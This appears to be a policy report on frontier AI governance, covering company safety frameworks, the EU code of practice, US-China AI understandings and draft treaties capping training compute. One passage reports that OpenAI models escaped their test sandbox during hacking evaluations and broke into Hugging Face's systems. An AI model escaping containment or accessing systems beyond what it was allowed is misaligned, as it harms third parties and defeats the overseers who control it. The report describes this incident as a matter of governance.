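| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
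| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Only six policies included conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published conditions for both parts of their Seoul promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably dangerous model.

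Even that count is generous, because it includes any condition, however weak. Microsoft's policy requires the company to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. By contrast, one of xAI's conditions for deployment was that a model should be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent. The scores measure only the written frameworks, so a company could score well and still ignore its own.

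*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public information to score 16 companies on eight commitments dating from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights. Companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so a zero does not prove that a company's security was poor, but it does mean that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its promise.

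Having few signatories did not guarantee compliance either. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to let officials test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given this access by late April 2024.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that keeps a demanding promise may lose ground to one that never made it. Developers have responded by making some of their promises conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards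 more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism and that the same update had made testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary.

Google DeepMind's policy contains a milder version. According to METR, the company may consider a dangerous model's security adequate if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. This test would be easy to pass if every developer's security were poor.

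Anthropic made the largest change. Its first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

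Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In two situations, it promises to delay a "highly capable" model, such as one that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

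In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make the same argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

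These promises do not cover the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it does not commit to doing so.

The second promise requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so it is easier to trigger when there are few competitors. Anthropic would have particular trouble getting this evidence about Chinese developers, because most of them have not published frameworks and American evaluators can't inspect these companies.

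Conditional promises can have value, since conditional restraint also sustains cooperation in repeated games. But each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met, and if each waits for the others to prove that they are careful, none of them has to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same pressure on companies and countries. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development together.

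### OpenAI applies its own rule

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to halt development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had to apply this rule in August 2026. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company could not rule out such capabilities in its coming model, Astra, and was pausing some work and slowing the model down.

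The decision followed an incident in which OpenAI models, during tests of their hacking abilities, escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes tighter security and wider monitoring of models' reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring needed about 20 percent more computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

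The promise led OpenAI to accept delay and expense that no law seems to have required. But the company judged the danger, chose the safeguards and decided when they were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework while applying it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for such assessments, which the company denied.

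A few weeks later, on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a new joint pledge by signing the White House accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment, and to give an internal team the power to ensure that these controls worked. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* but thinks it leaves important questions open.

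The accord, which no Chinese company signed, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. That principle does little for a company worried about its rivals, and that worry was Anthropic's reason for weakening its policy.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union has backed a voluntary document with a law, the AI Act, which imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe, whether or not they sign the document. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a provider that breaks them risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

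The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a way to show compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under that chapter, the text of which METR reproduces, signatories may continue developing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. They still define acceptable risk themselves, as at Seoul, but the rule applies regardless of what rivals do, and a regulator monitors compliance.

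Signing the EU code of practice has practical advantages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether a signatory follows the code, so the company does not have to prove compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

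About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, having earlier complained that other parts of the code were harmful to innovation (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). It must therefore show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules.

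Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties for developers and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Meta must still obey the AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers has signed either, but the Act also applies to them if they offer their models in Europe. This is a major advantage of having a law behind the code, because a company that refuses a pledge like Seoul's has no obligations under it.

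California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its framework therefore breaks the law, which gives it a reason to promise less. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also plans to use separate documents where legal requirements differ from its policy. Separating the documents probably makes the more ambitious promises easier to revise.

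### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing companies have accepted stricter terms than any AI developer. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for foreign brands. The next month, brands and two global trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. More than 200 companies eventually joined the Accord, which covered over 1,600 factories.

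Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. The brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to make them. If a union thought a brand had broken its promises, it could take the complaint to a steering committee and then to binding arbitration. The unions brought two cases in 2016 and settled both, with one brand agreeing to pay $2.3 million.

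The Bangladesh Accord had far more signatories than there are frontier AI developers, so companies can make enforceable promises even when there are many of them. Pressure after a visible disaster and the unions' right to bring a case both helped. Nobody has a similar right under the Seoul commitments or the White House accord, even though everyone would bear the risks. An AI contract could give that right to an independent safety body or an insurer.

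The brands also had power over the factories because they could take their business elsewhere. The closest equivalents in AI are chipmakers and cloud companies, which could refuse to supply developers that broke the terms. Nvidia's commitment under the White House accord would mean much more if it included a promise to do this.

AI developers would find other parts of the Accord harder to copy. It made factories safer without limiting how many clothes the brands sold, whereas a limit on AI development would restrict the product itself. Factory inspectors could see a missing fire door, but AI inspectors would need access to trade secrets to judge whether a model was dangerous. Walmart and Gap refused to join the Accord and helped set up a less binding scheme. The brands also could not ignore the host country. After pressure from Bangladesh's courts and government, a Bangladeshi body took over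 the inspections in 2020.

### Should companies sign directly?

The main argument for having companies sign is that they know what their models can do and how to test them. They are also few enough to act quickly. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by mid-September the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks. That month, Anthropic committed to admitting the outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Huamani and Chan report that Altman saw no need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety.

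Companies from different countries can also make joint commitments when their governments are not cooperating. Zhipu signed at Seoul alongside its American competitors, and Singer argued in 2025 that industry commitments could serve as a temporary arrangement until governments built a permanent one. The missing Chinese frameworks suggest that this cooperation has not gone far. A developer's signature also can't bind its government, which could give the work to someone else or order the developer to resume it.

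Legitimacy is another problem. When a few executives choose how much catastrophic risk everyone else must live with, those people have no vote and no right to complain, and the executives' companies profit from accepting more risk. Some developers accept that they cannot solve this alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among laboratories, combined with government measures that change their incentives and help monitor them.

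Signatories cannot bind companies that never sign. Thinking Machines, an American developer whose chief scientist signed the employees' statement, was not among the 20 Seoul signatories in December 2025. If the existing developers slowed down, a newcomer would have a better chance of catching up, and investors would have more reason to fund the attempt. The signatories could ask suppliers not to sell it chips, but established companies would probably need a government's permission to jointly shut out a competitor.

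## What governments have agreed on AI, in small and large forums

A limit on both American and Chinese developers would require their governments to agree. Between November 2023 and November 2026, the two governments reached five understandings on AI, all of them political commitments that are not legally binding.

| Date and place | What the two governments agreed | Can either side verify it? | What followed |
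|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, near San Francisco | To hold government talks on AI | Yes, since officials either meet or do not | One meeting, in May 2024 |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | The promise required no further steps |
| May 2026, Beijing | To open a new dialogue on AI | Yes | AI discussions during trade talks in September |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Partly, since neither can see what the other leaves unreported | No clear sign by early December that either was operating |
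| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in military decisions, according to Washington | No | No explanation of how it would work |

### One meeting in two years

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first promise near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. According to the White House, they agreed that talks between their governments should "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) describes the Chinese statement as vaguer. The statement listed AI with drug control and other subjects on which the two governments should cooperate.

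Officials met in Geneva six months later. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the meeting's failure to mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation moved from AI risks to politics and trade. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again on AI while Biden was president.

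MacCarthy and Schonander want Washington to send senior officials as well as technical experts next time. That might help, but the mismatch between the two delegations may have been a symptom of the disagreement, because a government whose main grievance is a ban on chip exports has good reason to send people who can argue about the ban.

### A promise that neither side wanted to break

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce this. Each already thought the policy was sensible, and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. The United States had published a similar policy in 2022.

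Such a promise does not need enforcement, because neither government is tempted to break it. Neither could check the other's compliance anyway, because no nuclear state would let another government look inside its nuclear command system.

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest the Lima statement as a model for later understandings. That model could work wherever each government would restrain itself anyway, but each would probably accept a limit on training powerful models only if the other did too.

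### Beijing, May 2026

An announcement by the American company Anthropic helped to bring the two governments back to the subject. On 7 April 2026, the company said that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. It invited selected organisations, none of them Chinese, to use Mythos to strengthen their own systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

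Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says Beijing first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. It then began to worry that American firms would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Lee thinks this worry gave China a real incentive to support rules on misuse and communication in a crisis.

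Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Guo committed China only to talks, which is less than the joint effort to keep AI from third parties that Bessent had described.

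The same thing happened with the summit's main slogan, "strategic stability". Both governments announced a relationship of this kind, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares their statements and finds that they meant different things by it. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity helps two leaders announce an agreement quickly, but their officials then have to discover what they disagree about.

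American specialists also disagreed about what the new dialogue should attempt. Chris McGuire wanted it to lead to safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines for AI-enabled hacking, biological threats and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in July, thought both ideas too ambitious and recommended that experts only exchange information about risks and how to test for them. The September agreement fell between these positions, with a crisis channel but no red lines.

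### Washington, September 2026

Officials prepared the September agreement during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI at a meeting on economic and trade issues in New York on 20 September. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the United States proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

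After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, China and the United States published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The Chinese account comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
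| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts are much more alike than those of November 2023 or May 2026, which suggests that officials drafted this part together. However, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own list.

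The promise is small, since a single conversation would count as an exchange of views. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

A working channel could still help in a crisis like the global cyberattack in the RAND exercise. A government that could immediately ask its rival whether an attack was deliberate would be less likely to retaliate by mistake, provided it believed the answer.

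China's record with military hotlines gives some reason to doubt that an AI channel would work when the two governments most needed it. In the commentary by Huang and colleagues, Isaac Kardon explains that Beijing has often cut off defence contacts to show displeasure and later offered to resume them as a concession, as it did after August 2022. Kardon calls it "a heroic assumption" that the Chinese military would answer the phone in a crisis.

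American officials also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Whether the dialogue met

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 10 November, Bessent said that the United States had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the leaders' next meeting to advance the dialogue. The two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the talks were still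 due and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI risks, but it mentions no session of the dialogue. The two governments kept to their schedule if the leaders' conversation counts as the promised exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the dialogue needed a separate meeting of technical experts, but by early December there was no clear sign that one had taken place.

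### Shenzhen, November 2026

The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen differ more than their accounts of September. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

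Xinhua's account contains no such agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a fuller Chinese version, doesn't mention military decisions either. It uses "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's suggestion that the two countries cooperate more on super intelligence, farm products and energy. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but its absence from China's published account would make it easier for Beijing to deny or reinterpret later.

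Bessent's description is also inconsistent, since the first part covers any military decision and the second covers only major actions. A commander who approves a list of targets and leaves the rest to software might satisfy one reading but not another. Udinmwen noted a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the Lima statement did, and each government has more reason to break it. Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons offers little advantage to a state with a secure arsenal, but letting drones choose their own targets could win a battle, especially if the enemy has jammed their radio links. A rival could not easily detect this, because a drone that chooses its own targets may look the same as one under human control.

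### Summits and the United Nations

Large groups have also agreed on AI quickly when the agreement required little of them. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi met, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration recognising that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm. In the commentary by Huang and colleagues, Matt Sheehan says such agreements matter symbolically, but he expects each country's own regulations to have more effect on how companies build AI.

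A large forum can lose one of the states that matter most, as happened at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 signatories, including China, supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary cooperation, along with more than 80 other signatories.

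In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions by consensus, one led by the United States and the other by China. In August 2025 it agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments on how to govern AI. In February 2026 members approved the panel's experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Majority voting allowed the appointments to go ahead, but US opposition will reduce the panel's influence over the country with the most frontier developers.

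Some groups exclude either the United States or China by design. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work on better ways of testing AI in November 2024, does not include China. China has proposed its own world AI organisation, and in July 2026 it also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These groups may improve testing or spread access to AI, but they cannot set shared limits on American and Chinese developers.

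### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons are the closest comparison with Shenzhen because they also concern the human role in military decisions. On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat, a news outlet, reported that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will bind them.

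The American and Chinese leaders covered similar ground in an hour-long meeting that also dealt with trade and Taiwan. But they left open most of the questions that have occupied the delegates in Geneva, such as which weapons count as autonomous and how much control a human must have. American and Chinese officials would probably need much more than an hour to agree on a written definition of "involved".

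The number of states explains only part of the delay in Geneva. The conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. But the main opponents of binding rules included Russia and the United States, which proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. A smaller group would have faced the same objections unless it left out a leading military power.

Britain now wants to try the G20, a forum of intermediate size whose members include the United States and China. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it in 2027 as president of the G20. The compact was still a proposal in early December, and Stan reports that the US government had already asked the G20 not to govern AI. The compact will achieve little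 on frontier AI without American consent, regardless of the group's size.

### What else explains the results

The American-Chinese record supports a modest version of the claim that agreement is easier with fewer parties. The two governments went from a general promise in May 2026 to matching texts in September, and they agreed to an incident channel, which none of the larger forums had produced. A warning system is also simpler between two states, because each has only one other to call. But 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley declaration after a few months of preparation, so negotiations between two parties are not always faster when the commitments are vague. No forum of any size has limited what a frontier developer may train.

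The number of parties also cannot explain the changes over time. The Geneva talks in 2024, which stalled, and the Washington talks in 2026, which succeeded, both involved two governments. The Mythos announcement, a change of president, and a trade war followed by a truce all came between the meetings.

Trade probably helped the two countries agree on AI. At the September summit, they also arranged to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each country and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. China listed AI seventh of the summit's eight outcomes. A modest agreement on AI gave both leaders something extra to announce while conceding little. If the truce collapses, the AI channel could end too, because the officials responsible for trade also prepared the AI agreement.

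*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who said that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chip controls. He said the US and Chinese governments might start there to show results and build trust.

The leaders' relationship may have mattered more than their interest in AI. Shenzhen was their third meeting of 2026, and they planned a fourth at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Yet he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, describes the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship more durable. The Geneva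 channel did not survive the last change of US president, and the new channel has not yet been through one.

The two governments also want different things. Washington is mainly concerned about misuse by criminals and terrorists and the theft of American models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI around the time of the Beijing summit. Beijing wants relief from export controls. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, and they expected it to tighten controls anyway. The Commerce Department did announce further chip restrictions three days before Shenzhen.

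MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the dialogue. They would let experts discuss how to make open-weight models more secure, but would not use the talks to press China to restrict such models. They also reject trading chips for restraint. This advice might prevent a repeat of Geneva, where wider disputes dominated the meeting. But it would also exclude what China most wants from the United States, which is the most obvious thing Washington could offer in exchange for limits on Chinese AI.

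## Draft agreements with a two-power core, and the states left out

Researchers have drafted agreements that would go further than the understandings between Washington and Beijing by limiting what developers may train. They disagree about which governments should start such an agreement and what the others should get for joining.

Scher and colleagues published the most detailed draft agreement in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define for legal purposes as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

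| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP, but within those limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
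| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that improves AI chips | Controlled or prohibited |

The main limit on training compute is lower than what developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Members could keep running those models, and could ask for exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

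The chip rule supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group with a small unmonitored cluster could do minor experiments but would struggle to train a banned model. The treaty gives members 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. That looks too short even under the proposal's own plan, in which finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years.

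The research limits are the most unusual part. Members would have to stop their citizens from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

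### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. They would appoint the head of a technical body, set its budget and pay for it. Either country could veto the body's decisions. Other states could join the treaty and suggest amendments, but the council could ignore their suggestions. Only the council could amend the treaty, and an amendment would bind every member as soon as the council agreed to it.

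Scher and colleagues want so few decision-makers so that decisions can be made quickly. If algorithms kept improving at their past rate despite the research ban, the main training limit would have to fall about eightyfold in four years to give the same protection. The head of the technical body could tighten limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A conference of 190 states working by consensus, like the one that negotiated over biological weapons, could hardly adjust the limits that quickly.

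The draft is designed for nearly every state to join, because a single outsider could defeat its purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it, but a treaty against superintelligence might not survive one failure. The draft therefore treats the number of states that must comply as a separate question from the number that must agree.

But even two vetoes could obstruct inspections. A challenge inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of its executive council vote to stop it. Each power would still have inspectors at the other's declared data centres and could use its own spies and satellites. But the veto would shield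 undeclared sites from inspection, and those are the hardest to find.

Because the authors do not expect governments to accept all this at once, they sketch a path that begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels, moves on to yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems, and only then reaches binding limits. The Lima statement and the incident channel agreed in September 2026 resemble the early steps, but the two governments have so far done nothing like the later ones.

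### How long a smaller pause would last

The case for bringing in other states depends partly on how soon they could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take six months if the United States paused alone and a couple of years if China paused too. They cite only a page of country trends by Artificial Analysis for these estimates and do not show a calculation.

The six-month figure still looks fairly accurate, since most later measurements put Chinese models three to eight months behind. The second figure is harder to test because no third country is close. As a rough check, suppose the next developer had a tenth of the leaders' computing power. It could match their paused models once algorithms became ten times more efficient. At a threefold improvement each year, that would take about 2.1 years, which is consistent with the estimate. But Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic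 progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the highest rate it would take about seven months.

A pause would slow outside states that are trying to catch up. Many of the best algorithms come from American and Chinese laboratories, which would have stopped work on them, and members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders. But a third state could start from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further, since the treaty would limit such training only for its members.

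Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that other countries would find it very hard to catch up with the United States and should not try to build frontier AI. But that argument assumes the United States is still advancing, and a leader that has paused is easier to catch. Two years therefore looks optimistic unless the two powers also keep chips from outsiders and stop publishing strong models well before the pause begins. Catching up would not necessarily mean immediate disaster, since nobody knows how far the paused frontier would be from superintelligence.

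### Agreements with other founders

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would begin with America's allies instead of its main rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes four institutions meant to make frontier development safer without stopping it:

- National regulators would assess the risks of training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the two-power treaty, and might later have to approve them in advance.
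- An International AI Agency would set common standards, check that members followed them and help spread the benefits of AI.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.
- The United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together in one heavily guarded project.

Belfield would in principle prefer the agency to include every main developer's country, but thinks it would more likely consist of American allies without China. Belfield cites the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to chip controls and the risk of Chinese espionage. The chip agreement could start without China because it needs the active support of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

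An allied group would be easier to assemble than one containing both the United States and China, but it would leave out the country with the second-largest share of frontier development. China would have no say in the standards and little reason to follow them except to obtain chips, and that reason will weaken as its own chip industry grows. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that no globally acceptable safeguards can exist without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. Belfield proposes negotiating monitoring with adversaries later, once the allied project exists and can offer them evidence about its own training runs.

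A third approach starts with middle powers instead of the superpowers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how companies use AI there, for example because its market is large. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, propose a coalition of such states in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. The proposal uses technical rules like those in the two-power treaty and concentrates on how to make the superpowers accept them.

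Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population, so that no country would have to confront a superpower almost alone. Members would then restrict trade in AI hardware and software with outsiders. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines, members would raise the penalties together, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. The hope is that one superpower would eventually join to put pressure on the other, leaving the last holdout isolated.

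The European Union and India together would narrowly meet both thresholds. Without India, which has almost 18 percent of the world's people, the coalition would need many more members. But India may want something different from a ban on superintelligence. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) observes that India and many countries in the global South judge AI governance by who has access to frontier models and on what terms.

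| | Two-power treaty | Allied institutions | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | The United States and China | The United States and its allies | States with a fifth of world output and population |
| Purpose | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Make frontier development safer | Halt progress towards superintelligence |
| Who has most control | Washington and Beijing | Washington | The coalition's members |
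| Pressure on outsiders | No chips, then sanctions, with force as a last resort | No advanced chips | Trade restrictions, then isolation, with force in extreme cases |

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the middle-power plan for its honest account of what it would take, including threats to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure, but sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate its AI policy. The coalition would also be vulnerable while it was still small. The United States or China could offer individual states better terms to stay out, and each state that accepted would leave the coalition smaller and its threats weaker. Chatham House describes such a bargain, in which a state commits to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access and security.

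### What new members could demand

Even at the start, the two-power treaty would depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to help track new chips. These governments would have no vote on the council, but they could refuse to admit inspectors or refuse to stop exports. The Cairo Review says that American controls on chip exports drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into the dispute with China, and that both still resist parts of the controls. They would probably ask for something in return for doing more.

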